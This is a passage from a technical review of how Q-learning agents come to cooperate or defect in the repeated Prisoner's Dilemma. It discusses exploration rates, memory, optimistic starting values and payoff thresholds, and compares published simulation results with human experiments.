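Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, found persistent cooperation well before Banchio and Mantegazza. Their payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the investment game's payoffs at g = 1.5, doubled and then reduced by 3. They studied the limit in which α goes to zero while ε stays fixed, and approximated it with α = 0.0001, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. The two learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for identical learners gives about 2.85 each, so differences between the learners lowered their payoffs but did not end cooperation.

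When the learners are unequal, the cycle is longer than in the example of A and B. One learner's Q(D) overtakes its Q(C) first, and that learner exploits the other until neither clearly prefers one action. The pair then alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, always by the same learner. As the exploited learner's estimates fall, it starts to defect steadily. Both learners then either return to cooperation or defect permanently.

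Whether the learners return to cooperation depends on how far their estimates have fallen. They return if Q(D) falls faster than Q(C) during mutual defection, but Q(D) falls less with each update as it gets closer to P. Wunder and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 1.2 for this game. When the estimates are below this limit, Q(C) falls faster even though it is updated far less often, and the learners never return to cooperation. Learners that start with low estimates can therefore get stuck in defection from the start.

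Wunder and colleagues found that where the learners don't lock in, each spell of cooperation lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε. As exploration becomes rarer, the learners spend nearly all their time cooperating.

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also let exploration go to zero but reached the opposite result, proving that ε-greedy learners defect nearly all the time in the long run. Dolgopolov kept α fixed and looked for stochastically stable outcomes, which are those where the learners still spend a positive share of their time as the probability of random moves approaches zero.

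The proof compares how easily random moves end mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A series of rounds in which only one learner defects is enough to end cooperation, whereas defection ends only if both learners cooperate at random in the same round. If exploration becomes ten times rarer, the random moves that end cooperation become ten times rarer, but those that end defection become a hundred times rarer.

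Wunder and colleagues' result is consistent with this because they took α to zero first. Each update then changes the estimates so little that random variation averages out, and an unlucky run of payoffs cannot push a cooperating pair into the trap. With a fixed α, such a run can, and given unlimited time one eventually will. Compte makes a related point about Banchio and Mantegazza's small-step limit, in which a trapped pair can never escape because the two learners never experiment at the same time.

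Softmax exploration changes Dolgopolov's result, because the chance of an accident then depends on the gap between the two Q-values. Leaving the most stable form of cooperation requires one learner to take an action it rates R − P lower. If α is high enough for one joint accident to be sufficient, leaving defection requires both learners to take an action they rate P − S lower. As the temperature goes to zero, the learners end up cooperating if

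2(P − S) < R − P

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal, so either outcome can persist. With R = 4.1, as in the experiment by Moriyama and colleagues in the previous section, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.1, so softmax learners would end up cooperating. If the learning rate α is low, both learners must happen to cooperate at the same time on several occasions to escape defection. Dolgopolov proved that defection always wins if even one of the two learners has a learning rate below some threshold.

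| | Learning rate α | Exploration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunder and colleagues | Goes to zero first | ε fixed, then reduced | Mostly cooperation, unless estimates start or sink too low |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Goes to zero (0.05 in simulations) | ε fixed | Mostly cooperation if ε is below the limit and starting values are high |
| Compte | 0.1 to 0.5 | ε fixed, 0.025 to 0.2 | Long defection with spells of cooperation |
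| Moriyama and colleagues | 0.25 | ε fixed at 0.1 | From 1% to 73% mutual cooperation, rising with R |
| Dolgopolov, ε-greedy | Fixed | ε goes to zero | Defection |
| Dolgopolov, softmax | Fixed | Temperature goes to zero | Cooperation if α is high and the payoffs allow it |

In all these results, defection is hard to leave once both learners have low estimates of cooperation. The results differ partly because α has two opposite effects. A small α helps a cooperating pair keep cooperating, while a large α helps a defecting pair escape defection. Starting values therefore matter most when α is small. Banchio and Mantegazza started their learners with high estimates, while Compte started them trapped in defection, which accounts for much of the difference between their findings.

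Xu and Zhao extended Dolgopolov's ε-greedy result to a wider class of games, including price competition, and to learners with a discount factor. They conclude that stateless learners cooperate because they have failed to learn the equilibrium, and that more exploration over a longer time would correct this. Their conclusion is right in the limit, but reaching the limit may take far longer than any real pricing program runs. For programs that never stop exploring, like those Meylahn and Schäfer study, the share of time spent cooperating matters more.

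Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition also show that the discount factor γ can matter, although Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on exploration does not depend on it. With a small constant exploration rate, sellers learned the competitive price when γ was below about 0.75. With a higher γ, early exploration inflates the Q-values, because each update adds a share of the learner's highest estimate to the estimate for the price it just tried. Undercutting the rival then earns less than the learner expects, so both sellers abandon low prices and can land on the same high price by chance. Wunder and colleagues found cooperation even with γ = 0, so inflated estimates are not its only cause.

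## What changes when learners remember the last round?

A stateless learner cooperates only while its estimates are out of date, but a learner that remembers the last round can prefer cooperation even when its estimates are accurate. It keeps separate action values after CC, CD, DC and DD (own move first), so its estimate for defecting can include the effect of the other player's reaction in the next round. If that reaction reduces the learner's later payoffs by more than it gains from defecting, cooperation has the higher value.

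### Three fixed points

A strategy is a fixed point if, when both players use it, it always chooses the action with the higher resulting Q-value. Usui and Ueda tested the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies by calculating the eight Q-values that each one produces. The strategies that can be fixed points are Always Defect, Grim, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Always Defect is one in every Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other two need a high enough discount factor. The required discount factor depends on the payoffs, and no discount factor is high enough for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

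The table applies Usui and Ueda's formulas to the payoffs in their simulations (T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0) with γ = 0.9. Each cell gives the value of cooperating (C) and of defecting (D).

| Last round | Both play Always Defect | Both play Grim | Both play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Both play Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | C 9, D 10 | C 40, D 15 | C 40, D 39.3 | C 40, D 31.6 |
| **CD** | C 9, D 10 | C 9, D 10 | C 33.3, D 37 | C 40, D 31.6 |
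| **DC** | C 9, D 10 | C 9, D 10 | C 33.3, D 37 | C 28.4, D 10 |
| **DD** | C 9, D 10 | C 9, D 10 | C 40, D 39.3 | C 28.4, D 10 |

Steady cooperation is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. A player who defects once against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift earns 6, then 1 in a round of mutual defection, then 4 a round again, for a discounted total of 6 + 0.9 + 32.4 = 39.3.

Tit for Tat fails after CD and after DD, where it prescribes defection but cooperating has the higher value. After CD, the other player is about to copy the learner's cooperation. If the learner cooperates again, both go on cooperating, which is worth 40, but if it defects, the two take turns exploiting each other, which is worth 31.6.

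More generally, a Tit for Tat player responds only to the learner's last move, so the learner faces the same prospects after CC as after CD. Tit for Tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD, so it can be a best reply to itself only if the two actions are exactly tied. In a donation game, this happens only when γ = c/b, which is 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1.

Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, used computer algebra to extend the check to all 256 pairs of strategies. They found no fixed point at which the two players use different strategies, so two learners with separate tables cannot settle on a deterministic pair in which one exploits the other. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that the three fixed points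 remain fixed points when both players have longer memories, and gave three examples of fixed points that use two rounds of memory. With two rounds there are 65,536 deterministic strategies, too many to check one at a time as before.

### Why Grim rarely leads to cooperation

After one random defection, two Grim players start cooperating again only when both happen to choose cooperation at random in the same round. In Meylahn and Janssen's model of exploration, if each player picks its move at random in a tenth of all rounds, two Grim players both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players both cooperate in 82% of rounds, because they usually return to cooperation two rounds after a random defection.

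The best reply to Grim can also be hard to learn. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed Grim player, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. At γ = 0.2, Always Defect is the best reply, but the learner ended up playing Grim. The learner's first defection ended cooperation for good, so it could update its value for defecting after CC only once. When they made the Grim player choose the wrong action 1% of the time, cooperation sometimes resumed, and the learner found the correct reply.

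### From Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

We can't tell from the list of fixed points which one learners will reach. Always Defect has an advantage if learners adopt best replies. According to Meylahn and Janssen, it is the best reply to nine of the 16 strategies, whatever the payoffs and discount factor. It is also the best reply to itself, so two players who have both adopted it and have accurate estimates will never switch to another strategy.

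Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners can nevertheless go from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift if certain starting estimates are too high. The proof covers self-play, where both players act from the same Q-table. Their experiments use the investment game with g = 1.8, which gives T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. They set γ = 0.6 and, in most runs, α = 0.1. Endless mutual cooperation is then worth 3.6 / 0.4 = 9, and endless mutual defection is worth 2 / 0.4 = 5.

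The table below follows one set of starting values that meets their conditions, without exploration. Q(DD, C) is the value of cooperating after mutual defection, and the other columns are labeled the same way. At the start, both players have just defected, and the learner rates defection higher than cooperation in every situation.

| | Q(DD, C) | Q(DD, D) | Q(CC, C) | Q(CC, D) | Current strategy |
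|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 7.50 | 8.00 | 8.50 | Always Defect |
| After 23 rounds | 6.00 | 5.98 | 8.00 | 8.50 | Lose-shift |
| After 27 rounds | 6.50 | 5.98 | 8.00 | 7.99 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Eventually | 6.69 | 5.98 | 9.00 | 7.99 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |

**Always Defect.** Both players defect and earn 2 in every round. Only Q(DD, D) changes, falling from 7.50 towards 5. After 23 rounds it is below Q(DD, C), which is still 6 because neither player has tried cooperating.

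**Lose-shift.** The learner now cooperates after mutual defection (DD) but still defects after every other outcome, which Bertrand and colleagues call the lose-shift strategy. The players alternate between mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection. Cooperating after DD earns 3.6, so Q(DD, C) rises. Defecting after CC earns only 2, because the other player acts from the same table and defects too. So Q(CC, D) falls, and after four rounds it is below Q(CC, C).

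**Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.** The learner now cooperates after both CC and DD. The players cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) rises to its correct value of 9.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that each stage takes time roughly proportional to 1/α. With α = 0.01, the initial period of defection in this example would last 229 rounds instead of 23.

In this example the players always make the same move, so they never reach CD or DC. The learner would defect in those situations, and so answer exploitation with defection, only because it started with higher values for defecting there.

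A stateless learner with similarly high starting values would also switch to cooperation, since its Q(D) would fall below its Q(C) in the same way. Memory matters when a player later defects at random. Against a partner who keeps cooperating, a stateless learner's Q(D) would rise towards 3.8 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.2, which is above the 9 for cooperating, so accurate estimates would favour defection. For a learner with memory whose partner plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a defection is followed by a round of mutual defection and is worth 3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24, so accurate estimates would favour cooperation.

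### Optimistic starting values

Bertrand and colleagues call the required starting values "optimistic enough". These values replace random exploration, because the learner tries cooperation once defection has turned out worse than its starting value. But they also have upper limits. The table gives the main conditions for g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6.

| Starting value | Condition | What happens if it fails |
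|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) | Above 5 | Q(DD, D) never falls below it, so the learner defects forever. |
| Q(CC, C) | Above 6.5 | Q(CC, D) never falls below it, so the players keep alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. |
| Q(CC, C) | Below 9 | Mutual cooperation lowers Q(CC, C), so the learner can return to defecting after CC. |

The figure 6.5 is the value of alternating when the next round is mutual defection, (2 + 0.6 × 3.6) / (1 − 0.6²). Players stuck in this pattern average 2.8 a round, compared with 3.6 for steady cooperation. The theorem also requires Q(DD, C) to start below 6.5 and Q(DD, D) to start below Q(CC, C).

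Bertrand and colleagues ran simulations that broke the conditions and reported that the learners then failed to reach Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. But without exploration, a Q(CC, C) above 9 need not permanently prevent learners from reaching it. If Q(CC, C) starts at 10 and Q(CC, D) at 10.5, with the other values as in the example, the learner twice goes back to defecting after CC, for one round each time. Each defection lowers Q(CC, D), and the second takes it below 9. Q(CC, C) never falls below 9, so the learner cooperates from then on.

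### Values learned from random play

A programmer can set suitable starting values in a table, but not in a neural network, whose initial estimates depend on random weights. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest first training the learner on random play, in which each player cooperates half the time regardless of earlier moves.

A random player doesn't react to the learner's moves, so the learner's expected future payoffs are the same whether it cooperates or defects. Only the immediate payoffs differ, and defecting earns more. At g = 1.8, defecting averages (3.8 + 2) / 2 = 2.9 a round and cooperating averages (3.6 + 1.8) / 2 = 2.7. In all four situations, the learner's values settle at 2.9 / 0.4 = 7.25 for defecting and 2.7 + 0.6 × 7.25 = 7.05 for cooperating, so it starts self-play with Always Defect.

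These values are also optimistic. A random player cooperates half the time, so both actions have higher values than they would against a steady defector, and the value for cooperating after DD is well above 5. But the values don't meet all the conditions of the theorem, because Q(DD, C) is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). The learner still reaches Win-Stay, Lose-Shift if it starts from these values with α = 0.1 and no exploration. It defects for three rounds, alternates for six and then cooperates for good. The conditions are sufficient, but this example shows that not all of them are necessary.

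### Adding exploration

Bertrand and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for learners that explore. If α and ε are small enough, the learner reaches Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or lose-shift with probability as close to 1 as desired, in time proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how far random moves can shift the learner's estimates. One update changes an estimate by at most α(T − S) / (1 − γ), which is 0.5 in the experiments with α = 0.1. If the learner makes few random moves before it changes strategy, the values it relies on stay close to what they would have been without exploration.

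This version is weaker in two ways. It counts lose-shift as cooperative, although two players using it cooperate only every other round. It also guarantees only that the learner reaches one of the two strategies, not that it stays there.

To see how much exploration the learners could tolerate, Bertrand and colleagues varied α and ε over a grid. They ran each combination 100 times for 2,000 rounds, with optimistic starting values. The smaller α and ε were, the more often the learners cooperated, and at ε = 0.2 they never did. (Here ε is the chance of taking the action the learner does not prefer.)

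Bertrand and colleagues attribute the failure at ε = 0.2 to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift no longer being a fixed point. But their equations for the Q-values imply that it remains one until ε reaches about 0.26. After CC, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

γ(1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)(R − P) − ε(T − S)] − (1 − ε)(T − R) − ε(P − S)

With their settings, the advantage is 0.76 at ε = 0 and 0.12 at ε = 0.2. The failure more likely occurs because the advantage has become too small for the learner to detect reliably. With α = 0.1, one unlucky round can change an estimate by several times 0.12.

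### A test with neural networks

Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate the Q-values. They trained a small two-layer network against a random player for 500 iterations, then had it play against itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The main text gives γ as 0.6 for all the experiments, but the list of settings for this one gives 0.8.

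In the five runs shown, the agents started with Always Defect and reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift after about 6,000 iterations, but they took a different route from the table learner. They first started to cooperate after CD, when the other player had just exploited them, then after DD, and later after CC. They went back to defecting after CD only at the end. The experiment supports the claim that self-play can lead to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but not the explanation that learners get there through lose-shift.

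### Two separate learners

Bertrand and colleagues' proof depends on self-play, although their abstract calls the conditions for cooperation "broad". Both players use the same table, so when they begin to cooperate after DD, they do so in the same round. Neither has to cooperate alone and receive S, the outcome that keeps stateless learners in mutual defection.

Separate tables remove this coordination. Suppose learners A and B start with the values in the example, except that B's Q(DD, C) is 5.8 instead of 6. After 23 rounds A switches to cooperation, but B's Q(DD, D) is still 5.98, above its Q(DD, C), so B defects. A then earns 1.8 instead of 3.6, and the pair reaches a situation that the proof without exploration does not need to cover. Their later moves depend on values that the example did not use.

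Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that self-play is the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, 2023) in which two separate learners still cooperated "most of the time". Those learners kept switching between strategies but mostly played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. A proof for separate learners would therefore have to establish how much time they spend in each strategy, which is much harder than showing that they settle on one.

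In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also simulated two learners with separate tables and one round of memory. All the Q-values started near zero. With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, both learners came to behave much like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players and cooperated most of the time. Learners can therefore come to cooperate without a shared table or starting values chosen separately for each situation.

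With other settings, the learners became more tolerant of defection by the other player, cooperation broke down, and Always Defect took over. Ding and colleagues suggest that tolerance may be an early sign of this breakdown. This fits the fixed-point analysis, since Win-Stay, Lose-Shift makes defection unprofitable only if the exploited player responds by defecting. Ding and colleagues describe the cooperative learners as having "strong memory", meaning a low learning rate, which makes old estimates fade slowly. All their learners remember just one round. They also found that exploration had no consistent effect on cooperation.

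In much earlier experiments, Sandholm and Crites rarely saw clear cooperation between separate learners with memory, and their payoffs may help to explain why. They used the usual payoffs divided by ten, and with these Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was not a fixed point. That left Grim as the only cooperative fixed point for learners with one round of memory.

Two separate learners can also fail to settle because both adapt at the same time. Meylahn and Janssen studied batch learners, which keep their strategies fixed for a long series of rounds and then update together. In the limit of infinitely long batches, each learner switches to the best reply to the strategy the other just played. Suppose A plays Always Defect, B plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and both strategies are fixed points, meaning that each is the best reply to itself. After the first batch, A switches to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and B switches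 to Always Defect. They swap back after the next batch, and this continues forever. In the first batch, B cooperates in every other round and A exploits it each time. In the second batch, B exploits A in the same way.

If the learners took turns updating, as in Usui and Ueda's method, the first to learn would adopt the other's strategy and the swapping would end. Meylahn and Janssen consider these cycles an artifact of updating both strategies completely and simultaneously, and expect them to disappear if the learning rate decreases over time.

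### High discount factors and differences between learners

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can be a fixed point only if learners are patient, but patience can also make learning less stable. In Goll and colleagues' model, stateless learners circle their resting point when γ is above about 0.75, but only if the two learners differ. Two learners with identical starting values stay identical because the model replaces random outcomes with averages, and at γ = 0.8 they eventually settle.

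The contrast is sharper above about γ = 0.95, because the resting point attracts pairs of identical learners and repels all other pairs. An analysis of identical learners alone would therefore miss the oscillations. Goll and colleagues' learners have no memory, so their model can't show whether separate learners with one round of memory would oscillate the same way.

Their simulations also suggest that optimistic starting values do not help every kind of learner. At γ = 0.8, some pairs that started with values around 0 cooperated for long spells, but no pairs that started around 25, the value of receiving T forever, did so. When both estimates start far too high, the estimate for whichever action the learner prefers soon falls, so the learner keeps switching between the two actions. This keeps both estimates about equally up to date, and without memory, the up-to-date estimate is higher for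 defection.

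## How does the temptation payoff affect the outcome?

A higher temptation payoff T increases the gain from defecting against a cooperator. For learners that remember the last round, cooperating is then the better choice only if defection leads to a larger later loss or the discount factor γ is higher. Stateless learners also cooperate more when they gain little from defecting.

### Two thresholds

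Suppose both players use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and have just cooperated. A learner that keeps cooperating earns R in this round and R in the next. A learner that defects once earns T now and P in the next round, when both players defect, and then R again from the third round on. Only the first two rounds differ, so cooperating is better if R + γR is greater than T + γP, which means

γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

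The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the other player cooperates then too. After a round in which only one player defected, each player's opponent is about to defect, and defecting is the better reply at any γ. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift therefore needs no further condition.

A player who defects on Grim earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is better if R / (1 − γ) is greater than T + γP / (1 − γ), which means

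γ > (T − R) / (T − P)

The table gives both thresholds for R = 3 and P = 1.

| T | γ must exceed, for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | γ must exceed, for Grim |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fails to deter defection. A defector gains T − R = 2 at first, then loses R − P = 2 in the single round of mutual defection that follows. Because γ is always below 1, the later loss counts for less than the gain. In general, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fails at every γ if T + P is at least 2R. Grim can deter defection at any T if γ is high enough, because its threshold approaches 1 as T grows but never reaches it.

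In a donation game, the thresholds are c/(b − c) for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and c/b for Grim. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 1/2 and 1/3. The threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is below 1 only if b is more than twice c.

Bertrand and colleagues prove the first threshold in Proposition 2.2. A later sentence in their paper has T − P in the numerator instead of T − R. This must be a slip, because T − P is always greater than R − P, so no Prisoner's Dilemma could meet the condition.

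Exploration raises the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Suppose S = 0 and each player takes the wrong action in one round out of twenty. Bertrand and colleagues' equations then give a threshold of 0.34 at T = 3.5, 0.65 at T = 4 and 0.98 at T = 4.5. At the highest of these thresholds, learners would need to value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

A smaller temptation also speeds up learning. Bertrand and colleagues varied g in the investment game from 1.75 to 1.9. Raising g over this range reduces the gain from defecting, T − R, from 0.25 to 0.1 and also raises R. In self-play without exploration, the players reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift sooner at higher values of g.

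### Where learners start to cooperate

Even when γ is above both thresholds, learners may settle on Always Defect, which is a fixed point at every T and γ. The sucker's payoff S appears in neither threshold, but a lower S affects learning by reducing the reward a learner gets when it cooperates and the other defects.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a rule that predicts when learners cooperate. In the simulations, two ε-greedy learners played each other, each with its own Q-table and a memory of one round. Their learning and exploration rates stayed constant, at values from 0.01 to 0.1. Schaefer ran 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learner settings.

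The rule starts from a simpler choice, in which a player picks either Grim or Always Defect for the whole game. With the usual payoffs and γ = 0.9, Grim earns 30 against Grim and 9 against Always Defect, while Always Defect earns 14 against Grim and 10 against itself. Grim is therefore the better choice if the other player picks it with a probability above 1/17, or about 6%. Economists call this tipping point the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect. If S were −10 instead of 0, the tipping point would rise to 41%, but both thresholds would stay the same.

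Schaefer then considered a population in which a share x plays Grim and the rest play Always Defect. Under the replicator equation, x changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (Grim's average payoff − Always Defect's average payoff)

This rate is negative below the tipping point and positive above it. Adding up its size over all x above the tipping point gives the total pull towards cooperation, E(C), and doing the same below it gives the total pull towards defection, E(D). A higher T weakens the first and strengthens the second. In the simulations, forgiving forms of cooperation began to appear at about

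E(C) / E(D) = K ε γ / (1 − γ)

where K is a correction that depends on the learning rate. The increase was sharp when γ and R were well above what Grim requires, and more gradual close to Grim's threshold. Lower starting values reduced the amount of cooperation but left this frontier in roughly the same place.

The formula describes the simulations well, but Schaefer estimated K from the same simulations and did not derive the rule from the Q-learning update. It is also odd that a calculation based on Grim works for learners that mostly cooperate in other ways. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if it could leave mutual defection, which excludes two Grim players. The pairs that counted were mainly two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players, two players who always cooperated, or two lose-shift players, who cooperate only every other round. Schaefer found no similarly clear rule when including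 unforgiving strategies.

### Q-learners compared with humans

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) varied the reward R, the discount factor and the number of rounds that learners remembered. They kept the temptation payoff T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12. Their 2026 revision focused on comparing Q-learners with humans in the same games.

Changing R while T stays fixed also changes how tempting defection is. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 3 and P = 1, the three games in the study have temptation payoffs of about 8.1, 4.3 and 3.2, and sucker's payoffs of −2.7, −0.7 and −0.1. A lower R therefore acts like a higher temptation payoff combined with a worse sucker's payoff, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

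The learners trained in fixed pairs, each with its own Q-table. They started by choosing entirely at random and explored less and less. Training stopped once neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Kasberger and colleagues then switched off learning and exploration and recorded 1,000 rounds of play from each pair, with 1,000 pairs in each setting. They measured exploration by the average number of times random moves alone would update each Q-value. This number was 20 in the main setting and 1,000 in a more exploratory one.

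The human players changed partners after each repeated game, and γ was the chance that a game continued for another round. Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 people for the four combinations that earlier experiments had not covered, and used existing data for the other eight.

The table shows how often learners with a memory of one round and α = 0.15 cooperated. The third column lists the cooperative fixed points that the two thresholds allow.

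| R | γ | Cooperative fixed points | Learners, 20 random updates | Learners, 1,000 random updates | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | None | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | Grim | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 32 | 0.9 | Grim | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.95 | Grim | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.5 | Grim | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 40 | 0.75 | Both | 0.4% | 0% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.9 | Both | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.95 | Both | 55% | 85% | 83% |
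| 48 | 0.5 | Both | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 48 | 0.75 | Both | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 48 | 0.9 | Both | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | Both | 60% | 91% | 88% |

At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, the learners almost never cooperated, although γ was above the thresholds for both Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (0.67) and Grim (0.4). Humans cooperated 60% of the time. This is the clearest case of learners failing to cooperate where the thresholds allow it.

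At R = 32 and γ = 0.95, the gap is reversed. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is not a fixed point at any γ, and the fixed pairs hardly ever learned Grim, but the less exploratory learners still cooperated 38% of the time. The more exploratory learners cooperated 8% of the time, and 92% of them ended up with Always Defect. This drop in cooperation suggests that much of the cooperation among the less exploratory learners came from poor estimates. With these payoffs, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would be an equilibrium only if γ were at least 18/7, or about 2.6, and γ cannot exceed 1. Kasberger and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing this result as a failure to learn Win-Stay, Lose-Shift where it is an equilibrium.

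When R and γ were both high, more exploration instead increased cooperation. At R = 40 and γ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 55% to 85%. Across the four games with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.9, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift became more common as exploration increased, and it was the most common strategy with 100 or more random updates.

With less exploration, many learners got stuck in lose-shift. At R = 48, 56% of learners used it when γ was 0.9 and 64% when γ was 0.95, which is why cooperation fell slightly as γ rose. Lose-shift is never a fixed point, because a player who defects when the other cooperates earns T instead of R and still returns to mutual defection. But at R = 48, defecting gains only 2, so a small error in the Q-values can outweigh the gain.

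The learning rate mattered mainly when it was very low. In the same four games, about 70% of learners with α = 0.05 always defected, compared with about 20% at higher learning rates. The low starting values may explain this. Each Q-value began at about 6 / (1 − γ), well below the value of endless mutual defection, 25 / (1 − γ). After 20 updates, the starting value still has a weight of 36% in the estimate at α = 0.05, but only 4% at α = 0.15. In the main setting, Kasberger and colleagues found broadly the same strategies with higher starting values.

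### What the comparison with humans shows

Humans cooperated more than the less exploratory learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The more exploratory learners cooperated slightly more than humans at γ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. The measure favoured the learners, because the human averages include rounds in which people were still learning the game, while the learners had finished training.

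The two groups also cooperated in different ways. Kasberger and colleagues estimated that Tit for Tat, Grim and their variants made up 83% to 95% of human strategies when R was at least 40 and γ at least 0.9. They found no humans using lose-shift or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

Part of this difference depends on how the learners are paired. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched learners within groups of ten, as in the human experiments, Grim became the main cooperative strategy and lose-shift disappeared. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Restarting the game between the same two learners did not have this effect, so changing partners seems to be the cause, but the groups of ten also trained for longer, which may have contributed.

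Using data from 24 experimental settings, Schaefer found a correlation above 0.8 between how often humans cooperated and how often learners in similar games acquired cooperative strategies. This makes learners and humans look more alike than the other study does, but the two studies don't conflict. In the table above, the correlation between humans and the less exploratory learners is 0.87, even though humans cooperated 29 percentage points more on average. The payoffs and γ are a good guide to which games will have more cooperation, but not to how much.

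### Longer memory and longer punishment

With a memory of more than one round, players can punish a defection for longer. Suppose they respond with k rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. Defecting doesn't pay if

(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)(R − P) > T − R

For k = 1 this is the threshold for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and as k grows it approaches the threshold for Grim. With the usual payoffs, one round of punishment is never enough to deter defection, but two rounds are enough if γ is above 0.62. Learners that remember two rounds therefore have a forgiving way to cooperate even at T = 5.

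Kasberger and colleagues found that memory had a much smaller and less consistent effect than R or γ. They adjusted exploration so that each Q-value received the same number of random updates whatever the memory length. Even so, in the less exploratory setting, learners with two or three rounds of memory often cooperated less than those with one.

With 1,000 random updates and γ = 0.95, a memory of two rounds raised cooperation from 85% to 97% for R = 40, and from 91% to 100% for R = 48. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, cooperation remained at zero regardless of memory length.

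The results at R = 32 and γ = 0.95 fit the formula well. One or two rounds of punishment are too few at any γ, and three rounds are just enough. The more exploratory learners cooperated 8% of the time with a memory of one or two rounds and 19% with a memory of three. The fit may be a coincidence, since Kasberger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### When taking turns pays more than cooperating

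A high enough temptation payoff breaks the condition that 2R exceeds T + S, so players earn a higher average payoff by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With R = 3 and S = 0, this happens when T is above 6. It never happens in a donation game, where T + S equals R + P, which is less than 2R because R is greater than P.

*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) simulates two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. The temptation payoff T is 100 in one and 500 in the other. Adding 300 to every payoff and dividing by 100 gives the familiar R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with T = 4 or T = 8.

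Both simulations began with mutual defection. At the lower temptation payoff, the learners came to cooperate in every round, and the key change was learning to cooperate after mutual defection. At the higher temptation payoff, they learned to take turns exploiting each other, which earned each an average of 4 a round instead of 3 on the rescaled payoffs. The key change there was learning to cooperate after exploiting the other player.

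These learners used a rule other than Q-learning. Each had one response to every combination of its own last move and the number of players who had cooperated. When a combination came up again, the learner compared its average payoff since the last time with its average over the last two rounds. If it had done worse, it reversed its response. It also reversed responses at random, with a probability of up to 25% when payoffs were low. This probability fell to zero once the learner's average payoff reached the highest average both players could achieve together.

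That last feature makes the result easier to obtain. The learners stopped exploring when they had found the best joint outcome, so they had to be told its value. A Q-learner isn't told this value, and it keeps exploring or stops on a schedule regardless of what it earns. Helbing and colleagues also present only one representative run for each temptation payoff, so the simulations show that learners can discover turn-taking but not how often they do.

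People can also learn to take turns, at least in a related game. Helbing and colleagues asked 24 pairs to choose between a freeway and a side road 300 times. Each player always did better on the freeway, but the pair earned most if only one of them took it. Seventeen pairs learned to take turns, often after many rounds. The players had a hint, since they were told in the instructions that varying their decisions could earn everyone an average of 100 points a round. The game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does worst when both take the side road.

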